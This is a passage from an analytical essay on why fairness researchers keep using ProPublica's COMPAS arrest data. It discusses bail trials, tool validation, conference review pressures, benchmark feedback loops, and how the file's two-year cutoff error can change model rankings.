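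risk score: set cash bail if p₀ > c

effect of bail: set cash bail if p₀ − p₁ > c

Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest after release. Cash bail would cut the first defendant's chance to 10% but not change the second's. With c = 0.2, the court sets bail for both under the risk rule. Under the second rule, it sets bail only for the first, because bail would burden the second defendant without making a new arrest less likely. No fairness metric computed from risk scores could reveal this difference, because both defendants have the same score.

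The difference p₀ − p₁ is the chance that the person is a preventable case minus the chance that they are a backlash case. If Dane County's 5% is right and there is no backlash, cash bail for everyone would be worthwhile only if imposing it on one person did less than a twentieth as much harm as one instance of the misconduct it is meant to prevent.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so estimating p₁ takes strong assumptions. In Utah, Imai and colleagues had everything the judges saw, including the officers' written accounts, and assumed that nothing else linked the decisions to later arrests. They then compared decisions made with and without the tool for a range of values of c, both with a penalty for unnecessary detention and without one. Neither set of decisions was better in every comparison. The worse they assumed cash bail to be, the more often the decisions made with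 the tool were better, as one would expect where judges are stricter than the tool. So a court can learn from the trial what the tool changed, but whether that was an improvement depends on how bad the court thinks cash bail is.

### How psychologists test a tool

The psychologists who validate these instruments have standards that fairness papers rarely follow. The best known is the Risk Assessment Guidelines for Evaluating Efficacy (RAGEE) statement, which lists 50 items that a study of a risk tool should report. Bao and colleagues compare it to a datasheet, which some machine learning researchers attach to a dataset to explain where it came from. A methods researcher could learn a good deal about a dataset from a study that reported all 50 items.

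Psychologists also test a tool across its whole range of scores instead of merging them into two classes. One of the two properties they check is *discrimination*, which here means how well the scores separate people who go on to have the outcome from people who don't, and has nothing to do with prejudice. They usually measure it by AUC, and a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment.

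The other property is calibration, which the two fields define differently. If 45% of the people whom a tool rates at a 30% risk have a new arrest, and this rate is the same in every racial group, the tool is calibrated in the machine learning sense. A psychologist would call it badly calibrated because it underestimates the risk. If instead 30% of them have a new arrest overall, but 40% do in one group and 20% in another of the same size, the tool passes the psychologist's check on the whole population and fails the machine learning one. A judge would want a tool that passes both. A paper that reports "calibration" without defining it could mislead a reader from the other field.

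Calibration can also fail when a tool is used in a new place, because the same score may go with a higher re-arrest rate in a county with more police. Agencies therefore commission local validations. Policy Research Associates (2025) did one for Pennington County, and the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* (2025) covers that state, which began using the tool in one county in 2017.

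Another standard is the length of follow-up. Pretrial tools are meant to be valid only until the case ends, which takes at most about two years, so researchers stop follow-up after one or two. ProPublica's two-year window is therefore a normal length, but it doesn't end when the case closes. The Utah analysis also counts arrests for two years from randomisation, whereas the Dane County report counts new crime only while the case was open, so the two trials' arrest rates are not directly comparable.

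These fields don't always meet their own standards. Bao and colleagues note that criminologists follow them less closely than psychologists do, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies measure calibration at all. Validation also doesn't settle whether a court should use a tool. It answers the first of their three questions, how well the tool predicts, and the Dane County trial shows that this answer may tell us little about the third.

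### What a task force now tells agencies to ask

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) gives agencies a procedure for deciding whether to adopt a tool. It comes from a task force led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court. Sorelle Friedler, who led the 2018 comparison of fairness algorithms, was one of its advisers.

Under the framework, an agency should first write down the problem it wants to fix, how the tool would fix it, and why a solution without AI wouldn't work as well. It should then compare the tool with the best alternative use of the same money. Tools that influence bail, sentencing or parole are presumed to carry substantial risk, and experts independent of both the vendor and the agency should validate them. Before full use, the agency should set success criteria and then pilot the tool against its existing practice.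 Afterwards it should record every time an official overrides the tool, with the reason, and reassess the tool each year.

An appendix in the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) focuses on how a tool alters risk and opportunity compared with current practice. For courts, it gives a higher risk rating to a tool that issues recommendations where judges now exercise fuller discretion, or that the defence would find harder to contest. It rates the opportunity as low if judicial training or a policy change would address the problem better.

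The framework would put Dane County's bail tool in the category "generally avoid", because a bail tool carries substantial risk and the opportunity there is low, since a randomised trial found no improvement in outcomes. Utah is harder to classify, because its category depends on whether the agency regards having fewer cash bail orders as a benefit in itself.

A methods paper that reports a narrower gap on ProPublica's data answers almost none of these questions. It doesn't compare the algorithm with judges' decisions or with any alternative except other algorithms, and it includes no pilot, so an agency could not use the result as evidence for adoption. The task force followed up with three case studies, introduced by Roberts (2026) in *Critical Case Studies*. They cover police report writing, public defenders' use of general AI tools and the classification of prisoners, but not bail, where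 the evidence is richest.

### Jail or a text message

Researchers who adopt an existing prediction task also adopt a view of what the prediction is for. The usual task is to predict a new arrest or a missed court date, and the usual response to a high score is to hold the person or make release harder. Bao and colleagues point out that this favours incapacitation, which means preventing crime by confining people, over rehabilitation. The task also makes detention look good because jail almost entirely prevents both outcomes, while the label leaves out the harm that detention does to the person and their family. Some legal scholars have tried to weigh that harm, and conclude that even a short detention is justified only for someone with an extremely high risk of serious crime.

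Missed court dates show how much the response matters. Bao and colleagues cite a 2020 study in *Science* by Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, which found that a clearer summons form and text messages before the hearing cut missed court dates for low-level offences in New York City by 13% to 21%.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if all were released. A tool flags 200 people, including 50 of the 150. Jailing all 200 would prevent 50 missed dates, but the other 150 people jailed would have come to court anyway. If text reminders worked as well as they did in the better New York result, they would prevent about 32 missed dates without jailing anyone. That estimate could be too high, because people facing serious charges may respond less to a text than people with a summons for a minor offence. A standard benchmark would not compare these two options. It scores the model on whether it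 identified the 150, and reminders would make the model's predictions look worse because some of the people it flagged would now come to court.

Reminders also need no prediction, since a court can send them to everybody. A risk score could still help to ration more expensive support. A scoping study by Policy Research Associates found that, to succeed before trial, defendants need stable housing, money, mental health support, transport and steady communication from people they trust. A county with twenty places in a housing programme has to choose who gets them, and it would want to know whom housing would help. That again depends on the effect of the housing rather than on the defendant's risk.

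Some critics conclude that researchers should stop trying to improve risk scores. Ben Green's *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020) argues that the tools appear objective but require value judgments, and that they lend legitimacy to a system of incarceration that reformers want to shrink. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas et al., 2018) proposes using machine learning to look for the causes of crime and ways to intervene, instead of forecasting what individuals will do. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) calls for data science to study how the justice system treats communities, arguing that scoring each defendant makes an institutional problem look like an individual one.

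Reformers answer that judges will keep making these decisions with or without a tool, and that their unaided judgement has its own biases. Both positions depend partly on a political view about whether the present system should be improved or replaced. Bao and colleagues don't take a side, but they insist that anyone who designs a risk algorithm is already taking part in the dispute.

Some evidence suggests that changing the rules can have a large effect without a new score. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, ended cash bail for most misdemeanours. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety* reports that the share of people arrested for misdemeanours who had a cash bond fell from over 85% in 2015 to about 14%, and the share the county held until their case ended fell from over 60% to about 10%. None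 of the risk-tool studies described above found a change nearly as large. These are before-and-after figures without a control group, but a drop of 50 percentage points is hard to attribute to a background trend.

New rules don't guarantee equal results, however. Since 2017, Massachusetts has required judges, who also have discretion there, to consider what a defendant can afford when they set bail. Shang reports a Harvard Kennedy School finding that the share of white people in pretrial detention then fell by 40%, compared with 3.1% for Black people.

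### Whether a fairer score is still worth having

A methods researcher could accept all of this and still reasonably object that judges use scores, that some scores influence decisions, and that a fairer score would surely do less harm than an unfair one. The strongest support for this objection is a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and others, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. The researchers trained a model on cases in which the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight or re-arrest. Because the court assigned cases at random to stricter and more lenient judges, they could estimate what many of the jailed defendants would have done after release. In simulations, following the model cut crime, which here meant mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, and it could do so while reducing racial disparities.

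Those gains assume that judges follow the model, and they depend on a model much more complex than the tools in use. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the Public Safety Assessment automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the commissioner, mostly because it would have set cash bail for more people who would have behaved well. A study of 62 judges found that a minority beat the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges made better use of details such as a violent charge against an adult, while weaker judges gave weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Forcing every judge to follow the score would improve the weaker judges' decisions but worsen those of the judges who beat the algorithm.

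The objection is therefore right when judges act on the score, their action changes what defendants do or what happens to them, and the gap that the algorithm narrows hurts people in that court. A court can check all three conditions. Utah meets the first two to some extent, since judges who saw the assessment set cash bail less often. But the benefit there came from an ordinary points-based tool that showed strict judges that many of their defendants were low risk. Neither trial compared a fairness-adjusted score with an unadjusted one, so neither shows how much a fairness algorithm would have added.

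## Conference deadlines, peer review and rebuttals

Researchers need a trial, or at least new court records, to find out whether a fairness algorithm would help defendants in a real court. The Dane County trial began in 2017, and Danser and colleagues reported its results in 2024. Machine learning researchers, however, usually work towards a conference deadline a few months away. Bao and colleagues' third reason is that this routine pushes researchers towards data they can get immediately.

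### From submission to decision

Three of the largest machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (short for Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has one deadline a year, and ICML grants no extensions, whereas journals accept submissions all year and may ask for several rounds of revision.

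Authors submit a paper without their names on it, with up to eight pages of main text at ICML and nine at ICLR. Usually three to five other researchers review and score it. The authors then answer the reviews in a rebuttal, and the reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, who is usually more senior, weighs the reviews and the rebuttal and recommends acceptance or rejection. Authors can submit a rejected paper to the next conference.

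The table shows the most recent round at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, taken from their calendars. ICLR takes place the year after its deadline.

| | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper due | 28 January 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Authors receive reviews | 24 March | 22 July | 5 November |
| Discussion with reviewers ends | 7 April | 3 August | 18 November |
| Decision | 30 April | 24 September | 16 December |
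| Days from reviews to end of discussion | 14 | 12 | 13 |

The previous round had similar deadlines. ICML's was 30 January 2025 and ICLR's was 24 September. ServiceNow Research's *Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), 2025* gives 15 May for NeurIPS. The main difference was that ICLR's *Call for Papers* planned a longer discussion, from 11 November to 3 December.

Authors have little time between a rejection and the next deadline. ICML announced its 2026 decisions six days before NeurIPS papers were due, and NeurIPS announced its decisions one day before the ICLR deadline. Authors whom ICLR rejects on 16 December will have until 22 January to submit to ICML 2027. If reviewers reject a paper for thin experiments, its authors have between one day and five weeks to add more, unless they skip a round and wait another four or five months.

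Submissions to machine learning conferences have grown quickly. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, of which it accepted 24.5%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR received about 11,700 for 2025 and, according to ICLR (2026), 19,525 for 2026, of which it accepted 27.4%. ICML received 12,107 in 2025 and accepted 3,260, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. For 2026, a copy of the Wikipedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning* gives 24,371. This is consistent with *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, which reports that the 497 papers ICML rejected for breaches of its reviewing rules were about 2% of submissions.

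Conferences have had to find reviewers just as quickly. ICML asks reviewers to have the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two published papers as a primary author, and it aims to give each of them five or six submissions. The NeurIPS chairs acknowledge that recruiting on this scale makes papers more likely to be handled by less experienced people, and that even experienced reviewers struggle with some of the newer topics. ICLR reports that about 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author among the reviewers. A fairness paper tested on arrest records is therefore likely to go to people who know machine learning but not the courts.

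### The request for another dataset

Reviewers often ask for more experiments, and the ICML review form gives them reason to. ICML asks reviewers for around three to five questions whose answers would probably change their evaluation of the paper. It also gives limited evaluation as an example of a weakness in a paper that gets a "weak accept", the lowest score in favour of a paper. A reviewer can ask for another dataset without knowing anything about where its records came from.

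Suppose a NeurIPS author read on 22 July that a new fairness algorithm needed testing on more than two datasets. The author would want records about people that include race or sex and an outcome to predict, and that anyone can download without applying for access. ProPublica's file meets all these conditions. Bao and colleagues add that its link to "Machine Bias" gives it prestige and that it has a reputation as real-world data. The author's code already runs on other tables, so adding this one mostly means choosing columns. The file is also small, so a laptop can train a logistic regression on it in seconds.

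Bao and colleagues described a rebuttal period of less than a week in 2021. ICML and NeurIPS still give authors less than a week for their first reply. ICML authors received their reviews on 24 March 2026 and had to respond by 30 March, according to AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*. NeurIPS set aside 22 to 27 July for the rebuttal. But authors can now add results for longer. NeurIPS (2026) told authors in its July newsletter that they could respond until 3 August, "including with additional results". ICLR allows a tenth page during the discussion to make room for new results.

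ICML is stricter. It allows one response from the authors, one follow-up from the reviewer and one more response from the authors, each of up to 5,000 characters. In 2025, authors could not revise the paper during the discussion, but they could link to new tables and figures. CoRL, a robotics conference, went further that year. Its *instruction for rebuttal* states that rebuttals are not for new experimental results and that reviewers should not ask for more experiments. Conferences can therefore choose to have rebuttals without new experiments.

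### How long court data take

An author who wanted records from another county would first need an agency willing to share them. Bao and colleagues write that researchers may spend years building the relationships that lead to access, and that politics can complicate those relationships. The agency will often require a data use agreement, a contract that limits which records the researchers may use and whether they may share them outside the project. Researchers often have to apply months ahead.

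Researchers then have to link records from the jail, the court and the pretrial agency, which may each use different identifiers for the same person. Staff may also have typed much of the information into outdated systems by hand. Mistakes are easy to make, and ProPublica's own matching was wrong in nearly 4% of the cases it checked.

Some information is not in any agency's files. The COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 questions, and a researcher who wanted similar data might have to interview people who have been through the courts. Interviews require ethics approval, which may restrict their length and content. People may also decline to take part, drop out, or give answers that make them look better.

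These steps would not fit into 12 days, or even into the four or five months between a rejection and the deadline after next. But a researcher could start early, spend two years obtaining court records, and then submit to the next conference. The pressure comes from competition. Bao and colleagues note that new methods may build on each other within a year or two, so a researcher who waits for data may find that other groups have already published a better algorithm.

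AI tools are probably widening the gap in speed between research on data that is already available and research that needs records from a county. In its call for the 2027 conference, ICLR suggested that experienced researchers might now complete the projects of five years ago in half the time, and asked them for "slow science" instead. Coding assistants can shorten experiments on data a researcher already has, but they do little to speed up a county's decision about whether to share its records.

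### What studies of rebuttals show

Bao and colleagues say that researchers "sometimes" run new experiments during the rebuttal, but cite no count. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) studies rebuttals in general, comparing scores before and after the rebuttal at ICLR 2024 and 2025.

In 2025, ICLR reviewers left 75% of scores unchanged and raised 23%. But most papers have four reviews, and one higher score raises the average if the others stay the same. The average rose for 5,807 of 11,431 papers, about half. ICLR accepted 56% of those papers and 8% of the papers whose average stayed the same.

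The rebuttal did not cause all of that difference. The papers whose averages rose had started with higher scores, 5.21 on average compared with 4.30, so many were probably better papers. Their authors were also more likely to have replied. The best predictors of a change in score were the reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores. Still, Kargaran and colleagues found that rebuttals with evidence did better than vague ones, and that nearly 20% of the papers ranked in the top 30% before the rebuttal fell out of that group afterwards. With an acceptance rate of around 30%, an author with a borderline paper has good reason to write a rebuttal.

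*Alternative Reviewing Rubric for Machine Learning Conferences* (Schaeffer, 2025) quotes a 2025 blog post in which ICML's organisers describe the effect of rebuttals on acceptance as "relatively marginal". Schaeffer reviewed for ICML that year and changed only 3% of scores during or after the rebuttal.

A security breach at ICLR 2026 came close to testing how much rebuttals matter. During the discussion period, someone released the names of authors and reviewers, and people began to pressure reviewers to change their scores. The chairs froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the rebuttal, and gave each paper a new area chair. According to ICLR, reviewers' opinions were then related to acceptance much as in earlier years. But the new area chairs had read the existing discussions and had to judge how they would have ended, so the rebuttals still had some influence.

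Bao and colleagues' argument would hold even if an extra dataset only slightly improved a paper's chances. Running an experiment on a free dataset takes perhaps an afternoon, while rejection delays publication by months. Authors who think one more dataset might persuade a reviewer will therefore add it, whether or not they are right. Some reviewers may give in for other reasons. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that reviewers were raising scores just to end long exchanges with authors, while staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

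*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, describes an audit of ICLR 2025 papers. Authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper during the rebuttal and did not fulfil about a quarter of them in the final version. Missing experiments were among the most common omissions. Perhaps authors ran the quick experiments and abandoned the slow ones, although some may have run out of space.

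None of these studies counts how often reviewers ask for another dataset, or how often authors respond by adding the ProPublica file. A researcher could find out from ICLR's records, since the conference publishes its reviews and rebuttals, including those for rejected papers, and keeps earlier versions of each paper. Comparing versions would show how many papers used the file only after the reviews arrived. So far, the claim that rebuttals in particular drive its use is based on what Bao and colleagues have seen as authors and reviewers.

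### Whether journals would use the same file

A sceptic could accept that court data take years to obtain but deny that conferences have much to do with it. Even if every machine learning paper went to a journal, the ProPublica file would still be free and new records would still be hard to get. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used the file in an article for a law journal, where there are no conference rebuttals.

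Comparing conferences with journals would help settle this. Journal authors would use the file less often than conference authors working on similar problems if deadlines were the main cause, and about as often if convenience were. The main surveys of datasets in fairness research cover only conferences and workshops, so they cannot be used to make this comparison.

Deadlines also cannot explain why authors choose this file in particular. The German credit data and the Bank Marketing data are free too, and an author can add either in an afternoon. A shortage of time gives authors a reason to use some free dataset about people, but their preference for arrest records needs another explanation, such as the fame of ProPublica's investigation or the need to compare results with earlier papers. *Beyond Incompatibility* gives the second reason and does not mention time.

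The difficulty of getting access to data is therefore probably the larger cause, and the conference calendar makes it worse. A journal reviewer can ask for better data and give the authors several months to find them. Authors could not meet the same request from a conference reviewer in July. Moving fairness research to journals would give authors more time, but they would still need data use agreements.

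### What ethics and dataset rules require

Conferences have added rules that could make authors think harder about their data. ICML requires every paper to include a statement about its wider impact. But where the likely effects are already well known, it lets authors use a standard sentence stating that the work has many potential consequences, none of which needs highlighting. A reader would not learn from that sentence that the experiments used arrest records.

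Reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics review. At ICML, the area chair first decides whether the flag deserves attention, and can dismiss it if the paper's contribution "could equally apply to many other applications". ICML's example is a purely theoretical paper, but a general fairness algorithm that happens to use arrest records arguably fits the description too. Ethics reviewers can comment and suggest changes but cannot reject the paper, though the program chairs can in extreme cases.

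NeurIPS authors complete a checklist that reviewers may use as a guide. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, because authors should benefit from being open about limitations. This encourages honesty, but it also lets an author admit that the data do not suit the claim and still publish.

Researchers who study the courts can also submit to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which takes papers from law and the social sciences as well as computer science. Selbst and colleagues' paper on abstraction and Simson and colleagues' survey both appeared there. FAccT gives substantive papers an audience, but it does not determine what NeurIPS or ICML reviewers ask for, and methods researchers can ignore it.

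The Evaluations and Datasets track at NeurIPS, which has its own reviewing criteria, has the strictest rules. A submission that introduces a new dataset must include a machine-readable description of its limitations, known biases, sensitive information and intended uses. An automated report checks whether the description is complete, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge whether it is adequate and to check which claims the dataset can support and under what assumptions. Anyone submitting ProPublica's file today would have to explain that it records arrests in one county and follows some people for less than two years.

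The track also welcomes audits of existing datasets and studies of a benchmark's flaws, and a benchmark study does not have to beat an earlier result. Barenstein's correction of the ProPublica file would fit there. But the documentation rules apply to new datasets, not to a methods paper in the main conference that reuses the ProPublica file.

One of these rules may even make it harder to replace ProPublica's file. Reviewers must be able to get a new dataset at submission without asking the lead researcher, which helps them check results. NeurIPS allows restricted access in rare cases, where there are ethical or public-interest reasons and an established and efficient process for granting access. A county that lent its records under an agreement covering one research team would probably not have such a process, whereas anyone can download ProPublica's file.

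## How one dataset became the expected test

Conference deadlines and slow access to court records explain why authors choose a free dataset, but not why they so often choose the ProPublica file. Bao and colleagues attribute this partly to a feedback loop, in which each use of a dataset gives later authors a reason to use it again.

### How the loop works

A dataset starts to become the expected test when researchers demonstrate an influential method on it. Others who want to improve on the method repeat the experiment on the same data so that readers can compare the results. After a few rounds, the dataset is the usual test for that problem, even if nobody ever argued that it was a good one. Reviewers then expect to see it. Bao and colleagues call leaving it out "a dangerous gamble" because reviewers may reject a paper that doesn't compare its method on established benchmarks.

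Reviewers also cannot tell whether an author left out the ProPublica file because arrests are a poor measure of crime or because they tried it and got a bad result. The author can explain the decision, but that takes up space in a short paper, and the reviewer may disagree. The first author to drop the file therefore risks a disadvantage that nobody would face if every author dropped it at once.

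Fast publication makes the loop harder to stop, because a benchmark can seem settled before anyone has examined the data. ProPublica published its file in 2016, and by 2018 Friedler and colleagues had included two versions of it in their comparison of fairness algorithms. Barenstein reported the two-year cutoff error in 2019 in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, observing that researchers had used the data as they were, apparently without checking closely for processing mistakes. By then, results from a corrected file would not have been directly comparable with the earlier ones.

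### How often researchers used the file

In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Fabris, Messina and colleagues counted how often fairness researchers used each dataset. They searched the proceedings of seven major conferences and many workshops from 2014 to June 2021 for titles containing words such as "fair", "bias" or "parity", and removed articles on other subjects. That left 558 articles, which used 226 datasets. The table shows the six most popular.

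| Dataset | What researchers usually predict | Articles | Share of 558 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 118 | 21.1% |
| ProPublica's COMPAS file | Whether a person has a new arrest | 81 | 14.5% |
| German Credit | Whether a borrower is a good risk | 35 | 6.3% |
| Communities and Crime | The violent crime rate of an American community | 26 | 4.7% |
| Bank Marketing | Whether a customer opens a term deposit | 19 | 3.4% |
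| Law School | Whether a student passes the bar exam | 17 | 3.0% |

Barenstein had called the ProPublica file perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field. By this count it came second to Adult, which draws on a census survey from March 1994, although the ProPublica file had been available for only the last five years of the period. The 14.5% share also understates how standard the file was in work on fair classification, the problem that most methods papers address. Simson and colleagues narrowed the same survey to papers that test fair classification on tabular data, and nearly half of them (69 of 142) used the file.

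More than 100 of the 226 datasets appeared in only one article. Some of them are not public, so other researchers could not have reused them. Fabris and colleagues still found many usable alternatives to the three most popular datasets. They also questioned whether those three suit general fairness testing at all, citing contrived prediction tasks, noisy data, severe coding mistakes and the datasets' age.

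These counts fit the feedback loop but don't prove it. The file would also dominate if it were the best public dataset about people, or the easiest to get. To show that use leads to more use, a researcher would have to find authors who chose the file because others had used it.

*Beyond Incompatibility* cites earlier use of the COMPAS dataset as its reason for choosing it. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the file that two earlier papers had prepared. That version has 6,908 records, which matches neither ProPublica's 7,214 nor the 6,216 left after Barenstein's correction, so readers have to go back to those two papers to learn who is in the data.

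### Concentration across machine learning

Like much of machine learning, fairness research relied on a few datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied how 133 machine learning research communities, such as those working on face recognition or sentiment analysis, used datasets between 2015 and 2020. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if a community's papers use all its datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

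By 2020 the median community had a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for dataset use. For comparison, Koch and colleagues cite income coefficients of 0.41 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. After accounting for the size and age of each community, they estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 over the period, with a smaller rise in language research. More than half of all dataset uses went to datasets from twelve institutions.

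Their results also indicate that a shortage of datasets cannot fully explain the loop. In more than half of the communities, at least 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use had been made for that community's own task. Yet in more than half, researchers used datasets borrowed from other tasks at least 57.8% of the time. So researchers were producing new datasets and then mostly testing on borrowed ones. The new datasets may have been smaller, worse or harder to obtain, which the study did not examine. The ProPublica file is also a borrowed dataset, since journalists assembled it to audit one program.

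Koch and colleagues do not think concentrating on a few datasets is always harmful. A research community needs to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good. Some data are too expensive or too private for most researchers to collect, and a shared dataset lets a small laboratory compete with a large one. A single agreed score also lets researchers quickly see whether a method is an improvement. These advantages depend on the score measuring something that matters, but for the ProPublica file it measures agreement with a faulty record of arrests.

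Software makes the standard choice even easier. Koch and colleagues note that machine learning researchers have developed tools for testing an algorithm on benchmark datasets with minimal effort. A prominent example in fairness research is AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM that includes code for loading the ProPublica file. A researcher who uses such code does not have to decide which columns to keep or how to code race, and may never look at the records.

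Loading the file through a toolkit can be an improvement. Papers that load it the same way can at least compare their results, whereas the papers that Simson and colleagues examined had treated race in eight different ways. If the toolkit's code also treats "no new arrest" as the favourable outcome, its users avoid the reversed labels that Bao and colleagues complained about. But they also inherit any mistake in the code, such as a failure to apply the two-year cutoff. It is unknown how many papers got the file through a toolkit.

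### Use of the file since 2021

"It's COMPASlicated" appeared in 2021. The best count of dataset use after that is a small check by Simson and colleagues, who recorded the datasets used in 2023 ICML and FAccT articles that had "fair" in the title and measured fairness between groups.

| Dataset | Uses up to June 2021 | Share of 280 | Uses in 2023 | Share of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84 | 30.0% | 13 | 20.3% |
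| Folktables | – | – | 10 | 15.6% |
| ProPublica's COMPAS file | 69 | 24.6% | 8 | 12.5% |
| Communities and Crime | 12 | 4.3% | 5 | 7.8% |
| German Credit | 26 | 9.3% | 4 | 6.2% |

The file's share halved, but this is weak evidence that the critique had any effect. The earlier sample covers only classification on tables of data. The 2023 sample covers any kind of data, including images, for which the file is useless, so the file's share would have been lower even if researchers' habits hadn't changed. The 2023 sample also covers two conferences instead of seven and is so small that a single paper changes a share by 1.6 points. Folktables, a new collection built from American census surveys, accounts for little of the drop, because the file's 2023 share would still be only 14.8% without it.

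No comparable count seems to exist for 2024 to 2026. Some papers still use the file, but they do not show whether its use is growing or shrinking, because a search for papers that use a popular dataset will find some either way.

The recent papers use the file for quite different purposes. In December 2025, Rahman and colleagues tested their framework on four "benchmark datasets": Adult, the ProPublica file, German Credit and a health care dataset called MEPS. The first three are also the most popular in the survey by Fabris and colleagues, in that order. In 2026, Kher and colleagues, Elzayn and Goldin, and Narla used the file to test general methods or theorems, and Daish and colleagues used it to write profiles of imaginary parole candidates. Akash and colleagues used it in software engineering, a neighbouring field.

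Saeyoung Rho, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim (September 2025) came closer to ProPublica's original purpose by studying the COMPAS scores themselves. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* presents a method for estimating how a score would differ if a person's race, sex or age were different. The data usually can't determine this exactly, so the method gives a range. They found higher scores for African Americans through what they call a spurious effect, meaning that race and the score are related through common causes, such as where a person was born. They also found a direct effect of age, with lower scores for older people.

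This is still a methods paper, because its main contribution is an algorithm. But its experiment investigates a question about COMPAS that only data on COMPAS can answer, whereas Rahman's experiments, apart from a case study on judges, use the COMPAS file as one of four interchangeable tests.

Researchers can also use the file to test large language models, by turning each record into a short description and asking the model whether the person will be arrested again. The usage counts don't list such tests separately, so they don't show how common this is. An additional problem with such a test is that the model may have seen the answers, or the dispute about them, during training, because ProPublica's records and their outcomes have been online since 2016.

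### Keeping the file for the sake of comparison

The clearest defence of using the file comes from *Beyond Incompatibility*, by Meike Zehlike and four co-authors, who knew the objections. They kept it because Kleinberg and colleagues, whose terms they adopt, had built their argument around the COMPAS case. They had other data, since they also test the method on artificial credit scores for 100,000 people and on product rankings from Zalando, an online shop.

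Their method, FAIM, starts from an existing risk score and calculates three replacements. The first is calibrated within each group. The second gives people without a new arrest the same distribution of scores in both groups, and the third does the same for people with a new arrest. Since no score can generally meet all three conditions, FAIM blends the replacements using weights the user chooses. A user who cares only about calibration gives the first score a weight of 1, and one who cares equally about all three conditions gives each score a weight of one third.

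It makes sense to demonstrate FAIM's compromise between three fairness conditions on COMPAS, the case that made their conflict famous, because readers know what each side wanted. But Kleinberg's theorem does not depend on this dataset, and there was no earlier performance figure on the ProPublica file for FAIM to beat. The artificial data already show that the method can move between the three conditions, and the ProPublica file adds a familiar illustration.

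The file's errors also affect this illustration unevenly. To calibrate a score, FAIM replaces it with the re-arrest rate among people in the same group who received that score. Suppose a researcher applies this step to defendants scored only as flagged or unflagged. On ProPublica's published file, flagged Black defendants would receive a new score of 0.63 and flagged white defendants 0.59. On the corrected file, the scores would be 0.55 and 0.49. The second replacement, which a user can blend with the first, would not change, because it depends only on people without a new arrest and the correction removes none of them.

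Zehlike and her co-authors answer part of this objection by acknowledging that the true outcomes are difficult to establish and pointing out that any check of a risk score needs some estimate of them. This is correct, and it means that their method has no disadvantage against its rivals here, but it doesn't make arrest records a good estimate. The abstract also suggests that FAIM may help to meet legal duties in criminal proceedings. A wish to compare results with earlier work cannot support that claim, which would need evidence from a court.

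The need for comparison is a good reason to use the file in some other situations. A researcher who writes new code for an older algorithm can best check it by reproducing the figure its inventors published, which requires the same data. Testing a published claim about COMPAS also requires the same data. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for a well-known dataset of Boston house prices, which remains public so that researchers can reproduce old results and study its social bias, but the advice is not to use it for anything else.

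Comparison with earlier work is a much weaker reason to use COMPAS when an author only wants to show that a new algorithm beats an older one. If the author copies the older algorithm's result from an earlier paper, the comparison is valid only if both papers prepared the data in the same way, which is unlikely given the range of treatments that Simson and colleagues found. If the author runs both algorithms again, the comparison is fair, but the author could have used any other dataset. In either case, the new paper adds another COMPAS result that the next author will want to match. *Beyond Incompatibility* does this too, because a later researcher who improves on FAIM will have the same reason to report results on COMPAS.

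### When a flaw changes the winner

A benchmark can be old or unrealistic and still rank algorithms correctly. The Adult dataset is unsuitable for studying incomes today, because $50,000 buys much less than it did in 1994. But if one algorithm predicts incomes better than another on the old records, it may well do so on new ones. A researcher can test whether a flaw affects the ranking by correcting it and running the comparison again.

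The two-year cutoff error in the ProPublica file can change the order of two models by accuracy. Accuracy depends on the share of people with a new arrest, p, and on a model's two error rates:

accuracy = 1 − p × false negative rate − (1 − p) × false positive rate

The two-year recidivism rate is 45.1% in the published file and 36.2% in the corrected file. In the example below, the first model makes errors at about the same rates as COMPAS, and the second flags fewer people.

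| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 32% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 54% |
| Accuracy on the published file | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy on the corrected file | 66.2% | 67.7% |

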